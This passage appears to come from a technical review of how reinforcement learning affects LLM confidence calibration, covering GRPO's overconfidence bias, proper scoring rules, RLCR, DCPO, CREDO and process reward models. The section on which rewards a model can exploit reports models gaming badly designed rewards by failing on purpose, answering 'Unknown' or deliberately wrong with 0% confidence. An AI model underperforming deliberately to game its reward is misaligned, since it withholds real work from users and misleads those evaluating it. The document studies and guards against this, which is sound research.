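If rewards aren't divided by the standard deviation, the large loss when the event doesn't happen outweighs the small gains when it does, and training correctly moves the model away from 90%. Dividing makes the gains and losses the same size, because the two halves of the group are always one standard deviation from the mean. Training then favors 90% over 70%, because 90% scores higher seven times out of ten. For the same reason, training favors 99% over 90%, and for an event with a true probability below 50%, the model drifts towards 1%.

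In larger groups with more varied predictions, the advantages are not simply +1 and −1. Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation for a prediction's expected advantage under GRPO:

expected advantage ≈ p × (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀) / σ₀

Here p is the event's true probability, and r₁ and r₀ are the rewards for the prediction when the event does and does not happen. In each case, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the model's current predictions. Without the two standard deviations, the formula would give the correct advantage. When the model's predictions cluster above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so dividing by them shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. This bias makes the model more confident, which widens the gap between σ₀ and σ₁ and strengthens the bias. In simulations with a true probability of 70%, GRPO's advantages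 were close to correct while the predictions were spread evenly, and the bias appeared once they began to concentrate. The derivation assumes large groups and ignores the dependence between a group's mean and its standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec also calculated the advantages for a Brier score reward and found the same pattern.

The first experiment used synthetic data with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes" outcome. A minimal model chose a prediction between 1% and 99% for each category. GRPO pushed the predictions to 99% where the true probability was above 50% and to 1% where it was below, which produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239. The other methods had an ECE of 0.005 or lower. Every method, including GRPO, reached 75% accuracy when predictions above 50% counted as "yes", so accuracy did not reveal GRPO's overconfidence.

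In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The rewards came from real laboratory measurements, and the model was tested on genes not included in training. ECE was 0.292 with GRPO, 0.038 with PPO and 0.040 with RLOO. GRPO without the division had an ECE of 0.036, which is strong evidence that the division is the cause. The effect is this large partly because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late step as the other methods to see where it would end up, although its reward on validation data had begun to drop early in training. A developer who kept the best earlier version would probably have had a less overconfident model.

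This bias matters when developers train models to forecast events or predict the results of experiments. It does not explain overconfidence after ordinary mathematics training, where the reward is 0 or 1 and does not depend on a stated probability. In that case, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages within a group but not which responses are better.

### Why studies disagree about calibration

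Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves stated confidence on reasoning tasks, and Yoon and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim in the title *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. The most direct evidence in *Thinking Out Loud* comes from DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-32B, each built by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled model. DeepCoder-14B was trained on programming and Skywork-32B on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues compared each with the distilled model it started from on AIME problems, two sets of science questions and a set of logic puzzles. ECE was lower after reinforcement learning in all eight comparisons, and AUROC was higher in six.

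The table puts their AIME results beside those of studies that report harm.

| Study | Starting model and test | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Stated | 25.8% → 40.0% | 0.534 → 0.515 | 0.674 → 0.556 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Token probabilities | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
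| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, seven tasks | Token probabilities | 78.2% → 80.6% | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Distilled 14B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Stated | 46.7% → 57.7% | 0.342 → 0.222 | 0.847 → 0.873 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Distilled 32B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Stated | 65.7% → 51.3% | 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.813 → 0.928 |

ECE fell in every row, so much of the dispute is about what a lower ECE means. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO degraded the reliability of confidence, although their results show a slightly better ECE and an almost unchanged AUROC. They attribute the drop in ECE to higher accuracy, which fits the size of the accuracy gain. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning before their experiment, so they measured only the effect of a further round. In the 14B comparison by Zeng and colleagues, accuracy rose by 11 points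 and ECE fell by 12, so average confidence hardly changed there either.

The 32B comparison is much stronger evidence of an improvement. Accuracy on AIME fell by 14 points, which is unexpected for a model trained on mathematics, but ECE still improved. If both versions were overconfident throughout, average stated confidence dropped from about 90% to 70%. The large rise in AUROC shows that the model's stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

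AUROC may have risen in some studies and fallen in others because the starting models differed. Ma and colleagues used a model with its long-reasoning mode off and limited its responses to 3,000 tokens during training. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested had learned to write long reasoning before the reinforcement learning and could use up to 32,000 tokens. Long reasoning can include failed checks and abandoned approaches, which give a model some evidence about how reliable its answer is. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy and stated confidence both tended to fall as the reasoning grew longer, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Ma and colleagues gave two other models the same training, but those models didn't use long reasoning either, so the results cannot test this explanation.

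The type of question matters too. On SimpleQA, distillation raised the ECE of two small models, from 0.625 to 0.719 for the 14B model and from 0.623 to 0.702 for the 32B model. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.705 for the 14B model and 0.624 for the 32B model. Reasoning probably helps less with obscure facts, since a model can redo a calculation to check it but has no similar way to check a half-remembered date.

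Results also depend on how the evaluator measures confidence. When Zeng and colleagues asked for it in a separate message after the model had answered, reinforcement learning lowered ECE in only three of the eight comparisons, and the 14B model got slightly worse on all four reasoning tests. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, positive calibration error rose on all five mathematics sets when they used token probabilities and fell on all five when the model stated its confidence. But the stated confidence became less useful, because its AUROC fell on every set.

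### Confidence before and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same problems. The first is supervised training on a stronger model's correct solutions, and the second is GRPO with a 0/1 reward. The third is on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token. The paper measures confidence by how sharply the model's next-token probabilities peak. This measure can rank responses or problems, but it is not a probability of being correct, so ECE cannot be calculated from it.

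They measured the model's confidence before it wrote anything and checked how well that confidence predicted which problems it would solve. They also sampled many responses per problem and compared a majority vote among all the responses with a vote among the most confident 10%. The figures are averages over four mathematics sets.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, ordinary vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
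|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised training | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence had an AUROC of 0.320, which means that when the model could solve one problem but not another, its confidence was higher on the unsolvable one about two times in three. Reversing the ranking would give 0.680, better than any other version, so the confidence did contain information about which problems the model could solve. It comes from the probabilities of only the first token of the response, and may reflect how the model has learned to begin its responses more than any estimate of difficulty.

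The same model's confidence was the most useful of the four once the reasoning was complete. Voting among its most confident responses raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while the same filter lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the other two trained versions. More than half of the gain came from AIME 2025, where it amounted to three or four of 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On AIME 2024, the model's confidence was almost the same for correct and wrong responses at the start and diverged after it had settled on an approach. The model trained with on-policy distillation had the opposite pattern, with higher confidence in its wrong solutions late in the response.

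This is consistent with a reward that scores only finished responses, because such a reward does nothing to make the model's initial confidence informative. If a system tried to save computation by skipping long reasoning whenever this RL-trained model was confident at the start, it would tend to skip it on the problems the model was going to get wrong.

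## Rewarding accurate confidence

A 0/1 reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a developer who wants accurate confidence has to reward it separately. This is hard to do without giving the model a reason to answer badly, because a model that deliberately gives wrong answers and states 0% confidence in all of them is perfectly calibrated.

### Proper scoring rules

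A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if someone who believes that an answer has probability p of being correct gets the best expected score by stating p. It is strictly proper if every other number scores worse. The squared error behind the Brier score is strictly proper. If the model states q, its expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

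The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. The logarithmic score, which is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper.

Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected error is p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so the lowest expected error is always at one end of the scale. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stating 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30. The model therefore minimizes its expected error by stating 100% when p is above one half and 0% when it is below.

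A proper scoring rule alone does not measure the quality of the answers. A model that reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is either certain to be right or certain to be wrong. That is why training on the Brier score alone produced the empty answers with zero confidence described earlier.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues combine the two goals in a method they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is

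reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, they earn 0.19 and −0.01. Substituting the expected squared error from above gives

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be correct also has the highest expected reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, less than any honest attempt. An abstention that the checker marks as wrong also earns 0, so this training still rewards guessing, but it also rewards stating low confidence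 in those guesses.

The logarithmic score does not work in the same formula. An honest model would then expect

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is p minus the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is. For an answer with a 30% chance this comes to 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still earns 0. The model would do better to fail on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

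### Which rewards a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out in general when such a reward is safe. They write f(q) for the reward of a correct answer at confidence q and g(q) for the reward of a wrong one. A safe reward has to make honest confidence optimal, and an honest model's expected reward must never fall as its chance of being right goes up. For an honest model that expected reward is

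p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

When honesty is optimal, the slope of the expected reward simplifies to f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel. The reward for a correct answer, f, must therefore be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one, g, at the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this only needs checking at the lowest confidence the model can state. RLCR just meets the condition, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Doubling the squared-error penalty lowers f(0) to −1 but leaves g(0) at 0, and the model then gets more reward by failing on purpose whenever p is below one half.

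Tan and colleagues also show that RLCR's reward equals a model's average score on a quiz where the penalty for wrong answers is set at random. They build on a quiz rule from Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Suppose an examiner draws t at random, with a density of 2(1 − t), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. Its average score is then 2q − q² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong, which is exactly the RLCR reward.

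Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards and measured accuracy separately for easier and harder questions. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can push a model towards overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. The second column shows the expected reward for an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right. When this value is negative, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward.

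| Reward | Honest 30% answer | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Correctness − squared error (RLCR) | 0.09 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Correctness − 2 × squared error | −0.12 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | −0.31 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
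| Squared error only | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a version of HotpotQA with some of the relevant sources removed, the exploitable rewards reduced the model's accuracy by a larger share on hard questions than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. Doubling the squared error, for example, cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by less than a sixth on easy ones. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath the model gave up on nearly every question, including easy ones. On BigMath it barely changed, although its accuracy on the hard problems was well below the level at which failing earns a higher reward. The exploit may not have emerged during training there. Or the model may have solved some of these hard problems nearly always and the others almost never, in which case giving up on the second group would barely lower its accuracy.

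A safe reward does not guarantee good accuracy either. The reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It meets every condition, but it produced an accuracy of only 29.2% on DeepMath's hard problems. The theory rules out an incentive to fail, but a reward can still make training harder in other ways.

Proper rewards can push the model's mistakes in different directions. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 90% or 50% under RLCR lowers the average reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. Under the hybrid, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05, so a model that can't judge its chances exactly does better to understate its confidence. In most of the experiments, models trained with rewards that, like the hybrid, penalize overconfidence more were less overconfident than models trained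 with rewards more lenient towards high confidence.

Squared error only slightly penalizes overconfidence near 100%, which is a weakness when errors are rare but serious. A model that states 99.99% confidence when its true chance of being correct is 99% makes a hundred times as many errors as its stated confidence implies, yet this lowers its expected RLCR reward by only about 0.0001. Under the logarithmic score, the same overstatement lowers the expected reward by about 0.04. Tan and colleagues found that the logarithmic score can be made safe with a weight of about 0.19, which kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training.

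### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two that contain the answer, so that some questions were much harder than others. In a separate experiment, they trained the same base model on 15,000 mathematics problems. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier, to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The out-of-domain columns show averages over six other test sets for the first experiment and five for the second.

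| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain AUROC | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR + classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
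| Mathematics, RLVR + classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Accuracy hardly differs between RLVR and RLCR on the tasks they were trained on, so it cannot explain the drops in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and from 0.26 to 0.10. The gain on HotpotQA comes mostly from adjusting the overall level of confidence. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with the 0.24 it would have scored by stating 62% confidence for every answer.

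On mathematics, the classifier had the same ECE as RLCR and was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. But RLCR needs only one model, and its confidence was better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, although its out-of-domain ECE of 0.21 is still high. Its confidences were also sometimes inconsistent. When the model gave several different answers to one question, its confidences in them added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, as they should, but to more than 100% on other test sets.

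The reward accounts for more of the improvement than the written analysis of uncertainty does. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. In the mathematics experiment, a warm-up on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 improved calibration further, lowering out-of-domain ECE to 0.18, but out-of-domain accuracy fell considerably, to 43.8%.

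### Does accurate confidence cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that a reward like RLCR's cannot avoid a trade-off, because improving accuracy and improving calibration move the model's parameters in opposite directions. They assume that the model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its correct responses. Training for accuracy makes correct responses more likely, which raises average confidence, but correcting overconfidence requires lowering it. That means making high-confidence responses less likely, and these are more often correct.

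The proof depends on a simplification. It treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for the calibration update, but making correct responses more likely also raises accuracy and so narrows the gap from the other side. Suppose the calibration loss is the squared gap between mean confidence C and accuracy A, and both are free to move. By the measure that Ma and colleagues use, the agreement between the two updates is then

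2(C − A) × (variance of correctness − covariance of correctness and confidence)

For confidences between 0 and 1, this covariance never exceeds the variance, so the expression cannot be negative when the model is overconfident. The conflict therefore comes from holding the target fixed and is not a general property of calibration.

RLCR can interfere with accuracy because the extra reward for a correct answer depends on the model's stated confidence. At confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, compared with 1 under the plain 0/1 reward. Unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, as GRPO does, a model that has learned to state low confidence on hard questions gains little from answering them correctly.

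The single score also applies to every token, so a badly chosen confidence can penalize good reasoning. Suppose a group contains two correct answers at 90% confidence, one correct answer at 10% and one wrong answer at 10%. Their rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.19 and −0.01, with a mean of 0.54. The correct answer at 10% falls below the mean and gets a GRPO advantage of −0.77, so training makes both its correct reasoning and its overly low confidence less likely.

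### DCPO: separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), which separates the reasoning and answer in each response from the stated confidence. The advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens depends only on whether the answer is correct, and the advantage for the confidence tokens depends only on how accurate the stated confidence is. In the example above, all three correct solutions would get the same positive advantage for their reasoning. The separation is incomplete because the same network produces both parts, so an update to one can change the other.

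The confidence reward is the negative absolute error, which would normally drive confidence to 0% or 100%. DCPO avoids this by changing the target to the share of correct responses among the several that GRPO already samples for each question. This share estimates the model's chance of success. If six of eight responses are correct, the target is 75%, and a confidence of 75% gives the lowest error. Across many groups, the best fixed confidence is the median of the group accuracies. For a question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time, with eight responses per group, the median is 75%, which is much closer to the true rate than 100%.

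Group accuracy alone gives right and wrong responses to a question the same confidence target, so the model never learns to distinguish them. Ma and colleagues therefore mix group accuracy with the response's own outcome, but this brings back some of the original problem. If the two are weighted equally and six of eight responses are correct, the target is 87.5% for a correct response and 37.5% for a wrong one. A model that cannot distinguish correct responses from wrong ones minimizes its absolute error by stating 87.5%, although 75% would be accurate. Tan and colleagues object more generally that DCPO's reward is not a proper scoring rule and so does not necessarily lead to calibrated confidence.

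In practice the mixture worked reasonably well. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as in their GRPO experiment and averaged the results over five mathematics sets.

| Version of DCPO | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target from single outcomes only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Target from group accuracy only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| One combined reward for all tokens | 57.3% | 0.258 |

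Using only single outcomes raised expected calibration error (ECE) by just 0.01, so the pull towards 0% and 100% did less harm than the theory suggests. Recombining the rewards did much more harm, which supports separating them even if the proof of a conflict does not hold in general.

### Comparing the accuracy results

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%, whereas Damani and colleagues found almost no loss. Fan and colleagues, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, have each since compared RLCR and DCPO while testing their own methods. The test sets differ from row to row, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

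| Experiment | Accuracy: correctness only | RLCR | DCPO | ECE: correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – | 0.37 | 0.03 | – |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | – | 0.26 | 0.10 | – |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
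| Wang, Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, eight mathematics sets | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, seven mathematics sets | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.199 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, four programming sets | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.182 | 0.075 | 0.153 |

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR was less accurate on average than GRPO, but the size of the gap depends on which GRPO result one uses. GRPO averaged 57.4% when the model also stated its confidence and 60.4% when they took confidence from token probabilities. The first is the fairer comparison because RLCR also has to state its confidence, and RLCR scored less than a point below it. That gap comes entirely from the two AIME exams of 30 problems each, since RLCR scored slightly higher than that version of GRPO on the other three sets. Their programming results are better evidence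 that RLCR reduces accuracy, because it scored below GRPO on all three sets, by between 1 and 5 points.

Fan and colleagues averaged three training runs and found that RLCR lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points in both subjects. Wang, Luo and colleagues found a small gain. RLCR probably lowers accuracy by up to about 3 points in some set-ups and not at all in others. DCPO avoided most or all of that loss in the three studies that tested it, but its calibration was less consistent. In the mathematics runs by Fan and colleagues, DCPO had a higher ECE than plain GRPO.

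### Widening the range of stated confidences

CalibSFT, the method that Wang, Luo and colleagues introduced, changes the model before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B and found that each gave a confidence below 50% less than 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model actually writes, so it has few chances to reward a low confidence. The update towards any particular value is proportional to

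probability of stating the value × (its expected score − the average score)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model states 95% confidence on nearly every attempt and 30% on one attempt in a hundred. Stating 30% scores 0.42 better on squared error, but the update towards it is only about 0.004 because the model so rarely states it. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems, than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

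CalibSFT widens the range with supervised training. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). It then selects equal numbers of responses for every target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it can learn to assign low confidence to wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning behind them.

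Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on the eight mathematics sets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of general questions. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on each group. The other four confidence-training methods compared, including DCPO, also improved on both groups. Neither stage was enough alone. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning improved the model's ECE but lowered its AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612.

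### Margins on confidence during reasoning

RLCR and DCPO reward only the final confidence. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2026) introduced RLCM, which adds a reward based on confidence at several points in the reasoning. The training program cuts the reasoning at each point, makes the model answer several times without further reasoning, and records the share of correct answers. A small network, called a probe, predicts that share from the model's internal state. The added reward is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the answers were correct, minus its average confidence at the other points.

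If the probe gives 70% and 60% at two promising points and 40% at an unpromising one, the reward is the mean of the first two minus the third, or 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25. Raising all three confidences by 10 points would not change the reward, so it depends on the gap between promising and unpromising points, not on whether the probabilities are accurate. The probe's own training keeps the probabilities realistic. It uses a proper scoring rule and does not alter the reasoning model.

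They started from a version of Qwen-7B trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's responses. They report that RLCM had the best accuracy and calibration on AIME 2024 and 2025 among the methods designed to improve calibration, while plain GRPO had the highest accuracy overall. RLCM and RLCR differ both in their reward and in how their confidence is measured. When they added a probe to the plain GRPO model, its positive calibration error on AIME 2024 was 0.108, compared with 0.243 for the RLCR model's stated confidence. Some of RLCM's lead over RLCR may therefore come from the probe rather than the margin reward.

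### Reading confidence from two trained tokens

CREDO, from Fan and colleagues, adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates confidence from their relative probability at a fixed position after the answer. If the model gives the high-confidence token a probability of 0.06 and the low-confidence token 0.02, its confidence is 0.06 / 0.08 = 75%. This value changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can reduce its squared error directly. When the model instead writes its confidence as text, the number is a random sample, and training can only score it and adjust its probability afterwards.

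The target is again half the response's own outcome and half the group's accuracy. With squared error, a model that can't distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones scores best by stating the group's accuracy, so DCPO's pull towards the more common outcome disappears. The mixture still makes confidence too moderate when the model can distinguish them. With groups of eight, a response with a 90% chance of being correct, on a question the model gets right half the time, has an optimal confidence of about 73%. CREDO also uses the confidence to improve accuracy, by giving more weight in training to responses whose outcome was far from the stated confidence.

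This table gives results for Qwen3-8B on the seven mathematics sets, from one training run per method. In the second row, the model was trained with plain GRPO, and a small separate component learned to predict whether each response was correct.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 | 0.179 |
| GRPO + separate predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.111 |
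| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.181 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 | 0.195 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.088 |

CREDO also led in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When Fan and colleagues used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model on programming and then tested the model on mathematics, ECE averaged 0.117 over three runs, against 0.170 with RLCR and 0.205 with DCPO. CREDO needs access to token probabilities, which a user who sees only the model's text does not have.

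The separate predictor achieved most of CREDO's improvement in calibration without any change to the reward for the answers. CREDO's larger advantage over the predictor is in accuracy, which was 5 points higher. Much of that gain seems to come from the extra weight on surprising outcomes. Without this weighting, CREDO's accuracy fell to 72.1% on mathematics, and from 61.4% to 57.2% on programming.

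## How accurate learned and step-level rewards are

RLCR, DCPO and CREDO all need a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. When no such program exists, or when the steps also need grading, a trained model can provide the scores. But these scores are predictions and can be overconfident, just like the answers.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Process reward models (PRMs) often learn from automatic labels. To label a step, a second model samples N continuations from the prefix, which is the solution up to that step. If K of them reach the reference answer, the step's label is K/N. Labelling a ten-step solution with 16 continuations per step takes 160 generations. Labelling requires reference answers, but the trained PRM can score solutions to problems without them.

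These labels are noisy. Suppose three of eight continuations succeed. If every success probability was equally plausible beforehand, the probability now follows a Beta distribution with parameters 3 + 1 = 4 and 5 + 1 = 6. Its mean is 4/10 = 0.40 and its standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 11) = 0.15, so the true value could easily be 0.25 or 0.55. Even if it is exactly 0.40, a second set of eight continuations would produce exactly three successes only 28% of the time. The standard deviation falls to 0.11 with 6 successes in 16 continuations and to 0.06 with 24 in 64.

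Such labels usually miss rare failures. If one continuation in a hundred fails, the prefix still gets 16 out of 16 about 85% of the time, the same label as a prefix that never leads to failure.

Given a prefix with label K/N, PRM training typically minimizes the cross-entropy of the score s:

loss = −(K/N) × ln s − (1 − K/N) × ln(1 − s)

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) objects that this treats a noisy ratio as an exact target, so the PRM may fit the noise. The objection is only partly right. When N is the same for every prefix, this loss differs only by constants from the negative log-likelihood of the count K. Over many similar prefixes, the noise averages out, and the score that minimizes the loss is their average success probability. A bigger limitation is that the PRM outputs a single number, so a user cannot tell whether a score of 0.40 is well supported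 or a guess.

### Whose probability of success?

If a PRM score is a probability of eventual success, a score of 0.8 should mean that 80% of continuations from that prefix reach the right answer. But that percentage depends on which model writes the continuations. A large model might finish a half-solved geometry problem correctly 80% of the time and a small one 30% of the time, so no single score can be right for both.

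Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the success probability of the model that produced the training labels, and q₂ is that of the model that will finish the solution. The first difference is the PRM's prediction error, and the second comes from the change of model. In the geometry example, a PRM that had learned the large model's success rate perfectly would overestimate the small model's by 50 points.

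They tested this with a process reward model built on InternVL3-8B, an open model that takes images and text. They compared its scores with the success rates of the model that produced the labels. The errors centred on zero for problems like those in training but were much larger on a geometry set left out of training. When a 2-billion-parameter model finished the solutions instead, the scores were too high on average even for familiar kinds of problem, and more so for unfamiliar ones.

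Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found the same overestimation in released PRMs. Their main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They generated continuations from each partial solution and compared the share that reached the correct answer with the PRM's score. The scores were most inflated for weaker models and for the AIME competition problems, which were harder than the calibration data. Their explanation is that success depends on the model and the sampling method, neither of which the PRM receives as input.

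The training labels may be another cause. Park and colleagues report that this PRM learned from a filtered combination of human and automatic judgements, so its score may partly reflect whether a step is correct. A first step that accurately restates a very hard problem is correct, but it is weak evidence that a small model will solve the problem.

### Correcting the scores

Park and colleagues corrected the scores for each language model separately. Using 500 training questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, they measured how often each model succeeded when continuing from prefixes of its own solutions. They then replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles (such as 10%, 50% and 90%) of the success probability.

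Each quantile has its own training penalty. For the 10% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 per unit of error when the prediction is too high and 0.1 when it is too low. The average penalty is lowest when only a tenth of the measured rates fall below the prediction, so the estimate is cautious. The table gives the ECE of the original score and of the corrected median.

| Model that finishes the solution | MATH500, original | MATH500, corrected | AIME, original | AIME, corrected |
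|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The improvement on AIME is large, even though the correction used no AIME problems. But a score of zero for every prefix would do about as well as the 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B, since that model solves about 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt. On MATH500, the gains for the two stronger models are small, and a version of ECE that weights all bins equally got slightly worse for both.

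Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, apply the same adjustment to every score. Park and colleagues found that these corrections often worked for weak models, whose scores were too high nearly everywhere, but typically failed on AIME. A new output layer can use the content of the prefix to lower some scores more than others.

Accurate probabilities matter when a system uses them to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one correct solution is

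n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

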